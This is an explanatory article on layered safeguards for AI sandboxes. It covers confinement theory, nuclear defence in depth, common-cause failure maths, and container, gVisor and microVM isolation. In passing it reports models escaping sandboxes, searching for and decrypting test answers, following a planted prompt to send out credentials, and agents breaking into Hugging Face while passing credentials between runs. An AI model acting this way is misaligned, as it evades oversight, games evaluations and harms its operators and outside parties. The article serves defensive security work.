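# Defence in Depth for AI Sandboxes: Layered Safeguards from Security Engineering and High-Containment Laboratories

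## What an AI sandbox is and why it needs more than one layer

An AI sandbox is a restricted environment in which an AI system can run programs and use tools without reaching anything else. Developers build sandboxes to test models whose behaviour they cannot yet predict and, increasingly, to let AI systems do ordinary programming and office work without constant supervision. Sandboxes have flaws like any other software, so operators add further safeguards, such as limits on the network connections and passwords available to the system, monitoring, and human approval of risky steps. Defence in depth is the practice of using several safeguards, called layers, so that the failure of one does not by itself cause harm. Layers can be technical, physical or procedural. The name comes from the military, but nuclear engineers formalised the practice, and biological laboratories that handle dangerous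 pathogens apply it through four biosafety levels.

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to fix a bug in a program. The agent must install a software package from a public registry, read the project's files and run its tests. Without a sandbox, the agent's commands run with all of the developer's permissions. They can read private documents and the keys to other machines and cloud accounts, change or delete files anywhere in the developer's home folder, and send data to any server on the internet. The package has the same access, because installing it often runs code that strangers wrote.

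The job itself needs far less access. According to Anthropic's 2026 account *How we contain Claude across products*, the default sandbox for its coding agent, Claude Code, lets commands read files but write only inside the project folder, and gives them no network access. The tests still run under these settings. Installing the package requires a network connection, so the developer permits connections to the registry alone. The agent's commands may still be able to read a key file elsewhere on the disk, but they have almost nowhere to send it. Both the file limits and the network limits are necessary. As Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* explains, an agent with unrestricted network access could send out any keys it can read, and an agent with unrestricted file access could escape the sandbox and regain network access.

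### The basic terms

An agent is an AI model connected to tools, so that it can run commands, edit files or call other services. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) uses the programmer Simon Willison's shorter definition, that an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". The model only produces text. The software around it, called the harness, gives it the task and checks its output for requests to use a tool. The harness runs those requests, adds the results to a list of messages and calls the model again, until the task is complete or the loop reaches its step limit. A sandbox limits which files, programs and networks the software inside can reach, whatever text the model produces. Containment is the broader aim of keeping a system from acting on, or leaking to, anything outside its permitted environment.

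Whether a sandbox is good enough depends on its threat model, a statement of what the safeguards must withstand and which assumptions they rely on. For example, a developer might plan for hostile commands but assume the operating system is secure. Anthropic offers its users a range of isolated environments, from a sandbox around individual commands to a separate virtual machine (a simulated computer with its own operating system), and advises them to choose one based on their threat model.

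The developer's assumptions include that the trusted computing base works, which is all the hardware and software that must work correctly for a security guarantee to hold. For the coding agent, this base includes the processor, the core of the operating system, the program that sets up the sandbox and any filter on its connections. It can also include part of the harness. In Claude Code, according to Anthropic, a privileged process outside the sandbox decides whether the sandbox applies to each command, and a persuasive planted instruction or a tired user's click can lead that process to run a command unprotected.

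Blast radius means the most damage a system could do with the access it has. In Anthropic's experience, better training and safeguards have made failures rarer, but the potential damage has grown with the agents' abilities and access. A year earlier, the company would have refused to give Claude enough access to take down an internal service, but its developers now routinely work with Claude with that much access.

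### Three sources of harm

Anthropic sorts the risks by where the harm begins. A user may misuse the agent, either maliciously or by ordering a destructive command without understanding it. The model may take a harmful action that nobody requested. Anthropic has seen its models escape a sandbox to finish a task, search a project's history for the answers to a coding test, and identify the benchmark they were being tested on so they could decrypt its answer key. An outside attacker may steer the agent by planting instructions in a web page, a file or a tool's output. This technique, known as prompt injection, works because the harness puts such material into the same list of messages as the user's request. Attackers can also target the harness or the network filter directly, as they would any other software.

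The distinction matters because safeguards differ in which of these they address. Asking the user for approval does little against a malicious user, and screening web pages for planted instructions cannot catch a shortcut that the model found on its own. A boundary around the environment protects more broadly, because a password that never enters the sandbox cannot leak from it, regardless of who or what tries to obtain it.

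In an internal exercise at Anthropic in February 2026, a researcher tricked an employee into pasting a prepared prompt into Claude Code. Among routine setup steps, the prompt included an instruction to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside server, and Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. Because the instruction came from the legitimate user, defences that look for departures from the user's wishes had nothing to detect. Anthropic concluded that only limits on file access and outgoing connections would have stopped the theft. A single prompt is too little evidence for a general failure rate, but the reasoning does not depend on the rate.

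The boundary also cannot stop harm from actions it permits. An agent with permission to edit a project can ruin it without crossing the boundary, and only the model's training, a monitor or an attentive person can prevent that.

### Confinement, the reference monitor and least privilege

Computer scientists met most of these difficulties half a century ago. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, described a customer who hands private data to a program that someone else owns. The confinement problem is how to let the program do its work while making sure it cannot pass the data to its owner. A leak, unlike a wrong answer, generally leaves the customer no evidence.

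Lampson's strictest rule, total isolation, forbids a confined program to call any other program. This is sufficient to confine it, but Lampson called the rule "quite impractical" because programs rely on the operating system for nearly everything. He therefore allowed a confined program to call others if those programs were also confined or the customer trusted them. Information can still leak through a covert channel, which is something not meant for communication that can nevertheless carry a signal, such as the load a program puts on a shared machine. The trusted part of the system must find every channel and close it or, if closing it would take too many resources, limit how much information it can carry.

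Later sandboxes have the same two weak points. They depend on something outside the boundary working correctly, and they must let some data through. In Lampson's example, the program's owner could receive data hidden in the invoice for the service. A coding agent must return edited code, which can also carry unwanted content.

For the trusted part, a design already existed. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, reported to the US Air Force on computers shared by people with different security clearances. The threat was a malicious user with a legitimate account who could run programs of their own choosing. Commercial systems could not withstand such a user, because their designers had expected accidents and built controls to contain accidents. Anderson's panel proposed a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device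 or another program against a list of what it may do. The mechanism has to meet three requirements:

- It is always invoked. If some programs bypass the check, they become part of the security apparatus and must meet the same standards. The idea of a trusted computing base grows out of this point.
- It is tamper-proof.
- It is small enough for complete analysis and testing, since otherwise nobody can know that it works in all cases.

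The panel checked GCOS III, a commercial operating system of the time, against these requirements. GCOS suspended its memory checks while system code ran on a user's behalf, and its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were too many to verify. Break-in tests could not establish that it was secure either, because when the testers failed to get in, the panel wrote, the system's security remained unknown. The operating systems beneath most of today's sandboxes are far larger than GCOS. Sandbox operators cannot show that the boundary is sound, which is the simplest reason to put a second safeguard behind it.

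*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) lists eight design principles in its chapter on *Basic Principles of Information Protection*, and two of them recur in almost every description of an AI sandbox. Least privilege means that every program and user should have only the access that the job requires. This limits the damage from an error and shortens the list of programs to examine when something goes wrong. Fail-safe defaults means refusing access unless a rule grants it. The paper favours this because mistakes are then easier to notice. An error in a rule that grants access tends to lock out a legitimate user, who complains, whereas an error in a rule that forbids access tends to let someone in, which normal use may never reveal.

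Smith (2012), in *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles*, judged that least privilege had become standard security practice, while simplicity and complete mediation (checking every access) had not caught on. Those two correspond closely to Anderson's requirements that the monitor be small and always invoked. In effect, the industry adopted the principle that limits damage but neglected the two that would have made a single barrier trustworthy.

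### Defence in depth, from trenches to reactors

The term "defence in depth" comes from the First World War. According to *Defense in Depth*, by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the French and German armies dug deep networks of connected trenches and strong points so that an enemy who broke the front line could still be stopped behind it. During the Second World War, engineers at the plutonium reactors in Hanford, Washington, borrowed the military language for their "lines of defense": trained operators, sealed fuel rods, shielding walls, backup cooling, and a last-resort shutdown device that would have destroyed the reactor to save the people near it. A 1957 report by the NRC's predecessor, quoted in NRC (2016), stated that even the destruction of the reactor core would not endanger the public unless two further lines of defence also failed.

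The early nuclear scheme had three levels: cautious design, control of operation, and safety systems for accidents the designers had foreseen. The reactor accidents at Three Mile Island in 1979 and Chernobyl in 1986 drew attention to what happens after these levels fail, and the scheme grew to the five levels set out in the International Atomic Energy Agency's *Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (1996). The agency's *Assessment of Defence in Depth for Nuclear Power Plants* (2024) still uses five levels to assess plants.

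Safeguards in other fields fit the same pattern when sorted by function. Some prevent the harmful event, while others detect that it has begun, limit its spread, or help people recover. One device can serve several functions, such as a network filter that blocks an upload (prevention) and raises an alert (detection). In the table below, the first two columns follow the IAEA report, and the other two are an analogy.

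| Nuclear level and its aim | Means at a reactor | Function | Counterpart for a coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Avoid abnormal operation and failures | Conservative design, high-quality construction | Prevent | No production passwords in the sandbox; writing allowed only in the project folder |
| 2. Control abnormal operation, detect failures | Control and protection systems, surveillance | Detect | An alert when a command tries to leave the sandbox |
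| 3. Control the accidents foreseen in the design | Built-in safety systems, accident procedures | Limit | A virtual machine around the sandbox |
| 4. Control severe conditions beyond the design | Additional measures, accident management | Limit | Cutting the machine's network connection and cancelling its access |
| 5. Reduce the effects of a large release | Emergency response outside the plant | Recover | Replacing leaked keys, restoring files, warning those affected |

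Other fields that borrow the scheme can easily miss two conditions in the IAEA report. First, the levels should be independent, so that the failure of one does not weaken the next. Second, having several safeguards does not justify running the plant while one is missing. An operator who switches off logging because the sandbox is strong breaks the second condition.

Independent layers are hard to achieve even in the nuclear industry. *The application of Defence in Depth in nuclear security* observes that the successive fences and walls protecting a site against intruders are not independent, because they all feed the same chain of detection, delay and response. Calling a design "defence in depth" therefore guarantees little, and Drouin, Wagner and colleagues (2016), in *Historical Review and Observations of Defense-in-Depth*, found that the nuclear field had not always defined the term consistently.

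### From hypothetical AI to everyday agents

Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy (2016), in *The AGI Containment Problem*, brought these strands together for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human breadth of ability. Their example was a laboratory test of a system trained only to get a high score at Super Mario Brothers. Human players have used bugs in the game to run their own code. A capable enough system might do the same to raise its score, then look for flaws in the computer running the game for the same reason. Pursuing this harmless goal could therefore lead the system to escape during the very test meant to reveal such tendencies.

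They wanted a container to block unintended inputs and outputs, keep logs beyond the AI's control, support automatic shutdown, make runs repeatable, allow a clean reset of the hardware and keep parallel experiments apart. Disconnecting the machine from the internet meets only some of these requirements. Because a capable system might find unknown flaws in any component, they proposed nested layers, with the outer ones open to attack only after the inner ones had failed, and intrusion detection preferably in the outer layers.

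Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017), in *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, explained that without detection, an AI could work through the layers one at a time and keep its progress. Detection lets developers notice a failed attempt and shut the system down. Babcock and colleagues also advised combining different kinds of mechanism rather than stacking similar ones. Every major sandboxing and virtualisation product they examined had had a critical vulnerability within the previous two years.

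They were also concerned about how much containment hampers the developer, and graded it as light, medium or heavy on that basis. Heavy containment could go as far as restricting an AI to a few yes-or-no answers. They predicted that researchers who did not expect a breakthrough would accept only the light kind. They regarded containment as a way to test AI safely while better solutions matured. Yampolskiy's later paper, *On Controllability of AI* (2020), calls powerful AI uncontainable and cites a proof by Alfonseca and colleagues that no procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether running it will harm people. A sandbox can refuse a network connection without making any such prediction, but the proof is a reason to doubt that it could screen every permitted action for harm.

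Light containment has since become common because it saves effort, a reason the 2016 paper did not predict. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's sandbox cut permission requests to users by 84 per cent, because commands inside the sandbox no longer need individual approval. The data company Snowflake offers a similar but still experimental sandbox, the *Cortex Code CLI sandbox*. On Linux, both products rely on the same isolation tool, bubblewrap, so a flaw in it could expose both.

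The environments around AI sandboxes have changed more than the sandboxing mechanisms. Babcock and colleagues worried mainly about the AI's own drives and about people inside or near the laboratory. An agent in 2026 may work on a personal computer that holds real passwords and constantly read text from strangers. Pirch and colleagues tested four popular agents of this kind, including OpenClaw, the best known, and found that all four failed to follow some long-established security principles. Each agent mixed trusted and untrusted text in one context. Each also enforced its file restrictions at the same privilege level as the code that handled incoming text, whereas a reference monitor would need to be isolated from that code. The researchers judged that established operating-system techniques could fix many of the weaknesses, but that some capabilities remained insecure by design.

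Anthropic's own record differs from the 2017 warning in one respect. Across its products, the widely used isolation software did not fail, and the failures came from parts the company had built itself, including a custom network filter. This record covers only the incidents that one company found and chose to publish, with the models it had by mid-2026. It still suggests that the newest and least examined code in the trusted computing base should be reviewed first.

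## How much protection extra layers add, and when they fail together

Suppose three layers surround a coding agent and each fails in one run out of 100. If the layers are independent, meaning that one layer's failure doesn't change the chance that another fails, the chance that all three fail in the same run is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million. Over 100,000 runs, the operator should expect 1,000 failures with a single layer and 0.1 with three. This product rule is the main numerical argument for defence in depth, but it requires that each layer could stop the harm alone and that the layers fail independently. Even a little dependence can change the chance that all three fail by a factor of hundreds.

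### Failures with a shared cause

A common-cause failure is one event or flaw that disables several layers at once, such as a bug in the operating system that runs both the sandbox and the network filter. The nuclear industry led the study of these failures, and Rausand and Lundteigen's *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)* traces the first guideline on modelling them to a 1975 reactor safety study.

The simplest model is the beta-factor model, which divides each layer's failures into two groups. A share β (beta) comes from causes that hit every layer, and the remaining failures strike one layer alone. If each layer fails with probability p, the chance that three layers fail together is approximately

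βp + ((1 − β)p)³

With p = 0.01 and β = 0.05, the shared part is 0.0005 and the separate part is less than one in a million. Together they give about 50 failures in 100,000 runs.

| Number of layers | Expected joint failures in 100,000 runs, independent layers | The same, with β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 10 | 59 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 50 |
| 4 | 0.001 | 50 |

Each new layer makes the separate part about 100 times smaller but does not reduce the shared part, which therefore accounts for most joint failures. On these numbers, the second layer is very valuable and the third adds little. However many layers the operator adds, joint failure can be at most 1/β, or 20, times rarer than the failure of a single layer. Lowering β from 5 per cent to 1 per cent, without adding any layers, would reduce the 50 failures to about 10.

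The 5 per cent figure is illustrative and was not measured in AI sandboxes. The model is also crude. It assumes that a common cause makes every component in the group fail at once, according to PTC's *Beta Factor Model*, a page in a software manual for reliability engineers. A real flaw might disable two layers and leave the third intact, which would make the estimate too pessimistic.

Testing can expose a large shared part but cannot confirm that a small one is absent. If 100,000 runs produced no joint failures, the operator could rule out a joint failure rate of 5 in 10,000. But at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 100,000, 30 times the product rule's figure. Butler and Finelli of NASA argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that where the required failure rates are extremely low,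 no experiment can justify the assumption that separately written programs fail independently.

### What an attacker keeps between attempts

So far, every run has started afresh. But an agent or intruder may try repeatedly, with a 1 in 100 chance of beating any given layer on each attempt. If it must beat all three layers in a single attempt, it needs a million attempts on average. If each layer stays beaten, it needs an average of 100 attempts per layer, or 300 in total. A fourth layer would raise the first average to 100 million, but the second only to 400.

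Resetting the environment erases the attacker's progress, and the benefit depends heavily on how often it happens. Suppose each attempt targets the next unbeaten layer, and the operator restores all the layers after a fixed number of attempts. The attacker then needs about 1,200 attempts on average if resets come every 100 attempts, and about 88,000 if they come every ten. Resetting only at the end of a long run therefore achieves little, because the attacker has time to beat the layers one by one.

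Detection works in a similar way, as Babcock and colleagues pointed out in 2017. If an alarm catches half of the successful attempts against the first two layers, and the operator restores everything each time, the expected number of attempts rises from 300 to only 700. An alarm that catches nine in ten raises the number to about 11,000.

These figures bear on a claim in OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). In July 2026, OpenAI's agents had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI concluded that, where an organisation uses several independent controls, a group of agents "must simultaneously circumvent the full suite of security controls". Even with independent controls, this is true only if the agents lose their progress between attempts. OpenAI warned in the same report that such agents can persist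 across tasks and build on one another's progress, and its own agents passed credentials and methods to later runs through a shared package service. The total effort such a group needs is therefore closer to the sum of the efforts needed to beat each layer than to their product.

A reset must therefore cover everything that preserves an attacker's progress. *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (Raftari, 2026) recommends treating any storage that agents can write to across runs as if it were built for communication between them. Wiping the sandbox doesn't clear this storage or invalidate exposed passwords, and it restores the flaw that the attacker used, so a second attack may succeed much more easily than the first. The operator also has to repair the broken layer and replace the passwords.

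### Separate authors, shared mistakes

Software engineers tested the independence assumption directly in the 1980s while studying N-version programming. In this method, several teams write the same program from one specification, and the system runs all the versions and accepts the majority answer. Its supporters used the product rule to argue that a majority would rarely be wrong.

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two universities each write a program to determine, from simulated radar data, whether to launch an interceptor missile. They told the students not to discuss the work with one another. Each program had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, so that the testing would not filter out the same faults from every program. They then ran all 27 programs on a million further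 cases and compared the results with those of a well-tested reference program.

Each program was very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 gave correct results in more than 99.9 per cent of cases. But Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that at least two programs failed together in 1,255 cases, compared with about 127 expected if failures were independent. In two cases, eight programs failed at once. In the preliminary analysis, every common fault occurred at both universities, so contact between classmates does not explain the overlap.

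The shared faults were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in exact arithmetic but not at a computer's limited precision. More than one programmer overlooked that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees, not only when it is zero. Knight and Leveson suggested, among other explanations, that some parts of a problem are harder for everyone. They did not blame the specification, which an earlier experiment had already tested. They concluded that N-version programming may be less reliable than the product rule predicts, but they limited this conclusion to one application and did not claim that the technique is useless.

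In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers. They combined five harnesses, 23 models and three programming languages to produce 69 programs, 48 of which passed the admission tests. Two or more of these 48 failed on the same case in 429 of a million cases, compared with 115 expected if they failed independently. The most common error was computing the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that encloses them. Changing the model, the harness or the language did not remove the overlap.

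Ron and colleagues also had every possible group of three programs vote. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group, which they regard as strong evidence that the method is useful. The details are less favourable, because one very poor program produced more than half of all the individual failures, and voting neutralised it. The other failing programs averaged about 406 failures each, and the groups that failed at all averaged about 416. Voting removed the unusual mistakes but not the common one, much as the beta-factor model would predict.

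Three layers around an AI system can stop an escape even if only one of them works, whereas three programs that vote need two correct answers. This advantage does not help against an escape route that all three layers leave open.

### Choosing layers with different weaknesses

Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, applied this research to deliberate attacks. They argued that probability describes a system owner's uncertainty about when and how the next successful attack will come. They were replying to some security specialists who objected that probability suits random breakdowns, not attackers who know what they are doing. Littlewood and Strigini conceded that the probabilities are often educated guesses, but even rough estimates can help in choosing between designs.

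Their main example was a pair of intrusion detectors, A and B, which watch a network for attacks. Let θ_A(x) be the chance that detector A misses a particular attack x, and let Q_A be its average over all the attacks that might occur. The same symbols with B describe the other detector. Then

P(both miss the next attack) = Q_A × Q_B + cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The covariance, written cov, measures whether the same attacks are hard for both detectors. It is positive if they are, zero if there is no relationship, and negative if each detector tends to be strong where the other is weak.

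For example, suppose that detectors A and B each miss 10 per cent of attacks on average. The product rule gives a joint miss rate of 1 per cent. If all the misses fall in one category that makes up a fifth of attacks, and each detector independently misses half of that category, the joint miss rate is 5 per cent. If instead A's misses all fall in one category and B's all fall in another, the joint miss rate is zero. The detectors' average scores are the same in all three cases, so an operator cannot choose well between pairs from those scores alone. Littlewood and Strigini therefore recommended measuring detectors by category of attack, and warned that the two best detectors may not make the best pair.

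They described three ways of making layers differ. Separation keeps layers away from common influences, for example by giving them different machines and power supplies, and can aim for independent failures. Forced diversity requires different methods, such as different algorithms for the same job, and could in principle make layers fail together less often than if they were independent. With tailored diversity, the designer makes each layer especially strong against the threats most likely to pass the others. For a coding agent, a second language model that screens text for planted instructions is likely to share some of the first model's blind spots. A network filter that refuses every unlisted destination would still stop a stolen password from being sent to one, even if both models judged the accompanying text harmless.

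Identical copies can also help, depending on the attack. If several servers have different strong passwords, an attacker who wants to disable them all must guess every password. But if all the servers share a flaw, an attacker who can exploit it on one can break into the rest with almost no extra effort. If one compromised server can corrupt the others, each additional copy gives the attacker another place to start.

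### The Swiss cheese model

The psychologist James Reason's Swiss cheese model is the best-known picture of layered defences in accident research. Each layer is a slice of cheese, and its weaknesses are the holes. An accident happens when holes in all the slices line up and a hazard passes through. Some holes come from active failures, such as an operator's slip. Others come from latent conditions, such as poor design or understaffing, which can exist for years before they contribute to an accident. The model helps investigators look past the last person who made a mistake to the conditions that let the mistake through.

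The Swiss cheese model has serious limits as a tool for predicting failures. It gives no estimate of how often holes line up, and it makes their alignment look like bad luck, which amounts to assuming that the layers fail independently. The holes in Knight and Leveson's programs lined up because people found the same things difficult. The model also shows a hazard making a single pass, whereas an agent can search for a hole in the first slice, get through it, and stay there while it looks for the next one. Finally, in the model, adding a slice leaves the others unchanged, which is not true of layers that involve people.

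### When people rely on each other's checks

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, US nuclear sites came under pressure to hire more guards. The political scientist Scott Sagan warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that more guards could reduce security. Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* reproduces long passages of his argument. Sagan gives three reasons.

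An extra component can bring new ways for the whole system to fail. Sagan gave the example of aircraft engines, assuming that 40 per cent of engine failures also destroy the other engines, for instance by starting a fire. If one engine is enough to fly, a two-engine aircraft crashes about 0.8 times as often as a single-engine one, but a three-engine aircraft crashes about 1.2 times as often. The chance of a shared failure grows with every engine here, whereas the beta-factor model keeps it constant as layers are added. Similarly, each extra guard might be working for the attackers, and a monitoring program with administrator rights in every sandbox may catch some attacks, but a flaw in it could open all the sandboxes.

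The second reason is what Sagan called social shirking, in which people make less effort when they expect others to do the job. Guards can shirk in this way because, unlike engines, they know about each other. An engineer may approve an agent's request quickly because a monitor will also check it, while the monitor's designer tolerates missed alarms because an engineer has to approve every request.

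Extra safeguards can also encourage riskier behaviour, which Sagan called overcompensation. His example was the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 after cold weather impaired both the main and backup rubber rings that sealed a joint in its booster rocket. The night before, four senior managers at the booster's manufacturer had dropped their support for a delay after an official reminded them that the joint had a backup ring. The sociologist Diane Vaughan instead attributed the decision to launch to an engineering culture in which risky launches had become normal. A developer who gives an agent wider access because its sandbox has a second layer could likewise be relying on a backup with the same weakness as the first layer.

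Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, agreed that guards affect each other's performance but replied that nobody had measured how strongly. In Sagan's illustration, a lone guard is 75 per cent effective, and each additional guard takes 15 percentage points from every guard's effectiveness. The force is then most effective with two guards, at 84 per cent, and useless with six. When Bunn instead multiplied every guard's effectiveness by 0.85 for each addition, the force peaked at about 92 per cent with five guards and declined only gradually. With a multiplier of 0.95, it rose to almost 100 per cent and stayed there well beyond 15 guards. Sagan's model also omits some benefits of larger forces. They can require two people at every critical task, and guards who expect to win are more likely to stand and fight.

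Later work has not settled the size of these effects. *How a System Backfires*, by Ghaffarzadegan, simulates a guard force using Sagan's hypotheses. Infiltration by insiders made security fall as the force grew, and shirking made this worse, but overcompensation did not reduce security by itself. Because the simulation assumes Sagan's mechanisms, it can show that his argument is coherent but not that real guards behave this way. Ghaffarzadegan also reports that another respondent, Apostolakis, doubted that extra guards count as redundancy, because one guard may not be able to do the whole job. In the transcript of *Insider Threats* (2017), a panel at CISAC, Stanford's centre for international security, Sagan later said that his exchange with Bunn had made them both realise how little good empirical work existed on insider threats.

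Bunn suggested collecting data from exercises in which mock attackers try to break in. The equivalent for an AI sandbox is to test all the layers together, with the usual staff approving requests and answering alarms. Testing the filter, the monitor and the reviewers separately would miss any effect they have on each other.

### How to check layers for independence

An operator can look for shared causes without estimating β. The procedure has five steps:

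1. List every layer, including those that consist of people.
2. For each one, record its software, the credentials that can change or disable it, its administrators, its power supply and hardware, and the assumptions on which it relies.
3. Mark every entry that appears more than once.
4. For each marked entry, suppose that it fails or that an attacker controls it, and cross out all the layers that depend on it. The layers that remain are the protection against that event.
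5. Separate the shared entry, or count the affected layers as one.

The table applies the first two steps to an imaginary coding agent whose harness runs on server A.

| Layer | Software | Credentials | Administrators | Power and hardware | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Linux on server A | Server A administrator account | Platform team | Server A, main supply | Linux has no exploitable flaw |
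| Network filter | Filter program, Linux on server A | Server A administrator account | Platform team | Server A, main supply | Permitted destinations are safe |
| Monitor | Language model reading the harness's logs | Monitoring account | Security team | Server B, main supply | The harness records commands accurately |
| Human approval | Approval page supplied by the harness | Employee login | Product team | Employee's laptop | The harness displays commands accurately |

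The sandbox and the filter share an operating system, an account, a team and a machine, so a flaw in Linux or a stolen administrator password could disable both. The monitor and the approval page both depend on the harness, so an attacker who controls server A could feed them false information. The four layers would then offer no reliable protection against one compromised machine. If the operator moved the filter to a machine with its own administrator account and had that machine send its own record of connections to the monitor, the filter and the monitor would still work after an attacker took over server A. The main power supply is also shared, which matters less if a power cut also stops the agent and more if the filter lets traffic through when it loses power.

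In *Defense Against Common-Mode Failures in Protection System Design*, Wyman and Johnson explained to reactor engineers that hardware failures with a common cause often occur at different times, which gives staff a chance to respond, but that identical programs in identical systems can all fail at once.

The assumptions column is the hardest to complete. A list of authors, machines and passwords would not have revealed the geometric errors that Knight and Leveson's students shared. Because the procedure can find dependence but cannot prove independence, the operator still needs to attack the layers in combination. Raftari points out that controls that each seem acceptable alone can together leave a way out of the sandbox. The operator should also repeat the check whenever a layer, an account or a shared service changes because, as OpenAI observed, several seemingly unrelated changes over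 days or weeks can combine to open a gap.

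## Isolating the running program, from containers to air gaps

In the table above, a flaw in Linux could disable both the sandbox and the network filter because both ran on one server and shared its kernel. The kernel, the core of an operating system, controls the machine's memory, files, devices and network connections. To open a file, a program must make a system call, which is a request that the kernel carries out with full control of the machine. A flaw in how the kernel handles the request can let the program take that control. Methods of isolation differ mainly in how much of the host machine's kernel a program can reach, and in what else must work correctly.

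Suppose the coding agent runs a test script that tries to open a settings file it needs in the project folder and a private key it does not need in the developer's home folder. Without a sandbox, the kernel opens both files because it checks only whether the developer's account may read them.

### Operating-system sandboxes

The lightest sandboxes add rules to the existing kernel. Four tools are common:

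- **seccomp** (Linux) filters system calls by type. It can stop the script from changing kernel settings, but it cannot tell the two files apart, because the filter receives only the memory address of a file's name and cannot read the name itself.
- **Landlock** (Linux) limits a program to a list of folders. The kernel opens the settings file and refuses the key.
- **bubblewrap** (Linux) gives the script a private view of the file system. If that view leaves out the home folder, the kernel reports that the key does not exist.
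- **Seatbelt** (macOS) makes the kernel compare each request with a written policy, with much the same result as Landlock.

*Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) combines the first two. Landlock and seccomp enforce every rule that is fixed before the script starts. Other rules depend on values known only while it runs, such as the address it connects to. For these, the kernel pauses the call and passes it to a supervisor, a separate program outside the sandbox. The supervisor copies the value, checks the copy and uses it to perform the operation itself. If it only approved the original call, another part of the script could change the value after the check but before the kernel used it.

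All ten of Wang and Zheng's tests of permitted and forbidden actions gave the result the policy required. Python, Node and two common build and test tools ran unmodified once they had access to their temporary folders. But the kernel still opens the file, and a flaw in any system call that the rules permit could defeat all the rules. Wang and Zheng trust the kernel, the supervisor and the harness, and exclude kernel flaws from their threat model. They recommend a microVM instead for hostile programs from several customers on one machine.

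### Containers

A container packages a program with the files it needs, and the kernel gives the program a separate view of files, processes and networks. The script finds the settings file because the developer has shared the project folder with the container, but it doesn't find the key unless the developer has shared the whole home folder for convenience. The script's request still goes to the host's kernel, so the trusted part includes that kernel, along with the software that sets up the container, usually a program called runc.

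*AI Code Sandboxes* (Andronchik and Lokhmakov, 2026) compares five sandbox products on one Linux server. It counts four vulnerabilities published in runc in the 24 months to May 2026, all of which could let a program escape its container. Over the same period, the Linux kernel had about 3,500. A program in a container can reach only some of those, but they include every one that an ordinary program can trigger.

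AI systems can exploit such weaknesses. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) introduced a benchmark for container breakouts in March 2026, and *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) reports that capable models can find and exploit weaknesses that testers have planted. This result does not show how often a carefully configured container would fail.

### gVisor's substitute kernel

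gVisor, which Google developed, puts a second kernel between the program and the host. This part, the Sentry, acts as a kernel for the script but, as gVisor explains, runs as an ordinary program from the host's point of view. It handles each system call with its own code and passes none straight through.

When the script tries to open the settings file, the call goes to the Sentry. The Sentry is not allowed to open host files, so it sends a request to the Gofer, a separate process that manages the container's files. The Gofer opens the file and returns a handle, which the Sentry uses to read the contents. (An optional setting lets the Sentry open files directly.) The script cannot reach the key unless someone has placed it among the container's files.

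To take over the host, an attacker would normally need one flaw in the Sentry and another in the small part of the host kernel that the Sentry can call. gVisor's *Security Model* argues that the Sentry and the kernel are unlikely to contain the same flaws, because different people wrote them. Knight and Leveson's experiment is a reason for caution about that argument. A firmer advantage is that the Sentry is written in Go, which prevents many of the memory errors common in kernels written in C. gVisor offers little defence against attacks on the hardware, such as inferring another program's data from the timing of a shared processor.

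### MicroVMs

In a virtual machine, the script has its own complete guest kernel. The guest kernel looks up the settings file on a virtual disk and requests the matching blocks of data. The virtual machine monitor, a program on the host, reads those blocks from a disk image. The host kernel never handles the file's name, and the virtual disk doesn't contain the key. A microVM is a virtual machine with only a few simple virtual devices, so it starts quickly and has less code to attack. The best-known microVM monitor is Firecracker, which Amazon uses for some of its cloud services.

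A script that takes over the guest kernel controls only the virtual machine. To escape it, the script needs a flaw in the monitor, in the part of the host kernel that runs virtual machines, or in the processor. Andronchik and Lokhmakov found two published vulnerabilities in Firecracker in the 24 months they studied. Both were from 2026 and could affect the host, although nobody had published a complete takeover. They found none in libkrun, a third microVM engine, but declined to rank it because its developers run no automated search for flaws, and the lack of published vulnerabilities may only mean that nobody has looked.

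gVisor's developers add that a virtual machine is not safer by definition, since the code that imitates a hardware device can be more complicated than a system call. The product around the engine matters as well. Developers of the isolation engines released fixes on the day they disclosed each flaw, but Andronchik and Lokhmakov found that products built on those engines lagged by anything from no time to more than 471 days. An old microVM could be a worse choice than an up-to-date container.

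### What the stronger boundaries cost

The system-call and vulnerability counts below come from Andronchik and Lokhmakov. The start-up times come from Wang and Zheng, who tested only Sandlock and Docker themselves; their figures for gVisor and Firecracker are rough.

| Method | Kernel | System calls that can reach the host kernel | Published vulnerabilities, 24 months to May 2026 | Start-up | Compatibility |
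|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating-system sandbox (Sandlock) | Shared with the host | Not counted; permitted calls go straight to the host | Not counted | 6 ms | Common developer tools ran unmodified; needs a recent Linux |
| Container (Docker with runc) | Shared with the host | 361 under Docker's default filter | 4 in runc, all escapes | About 300 ms | Runs more programs than gVisor |
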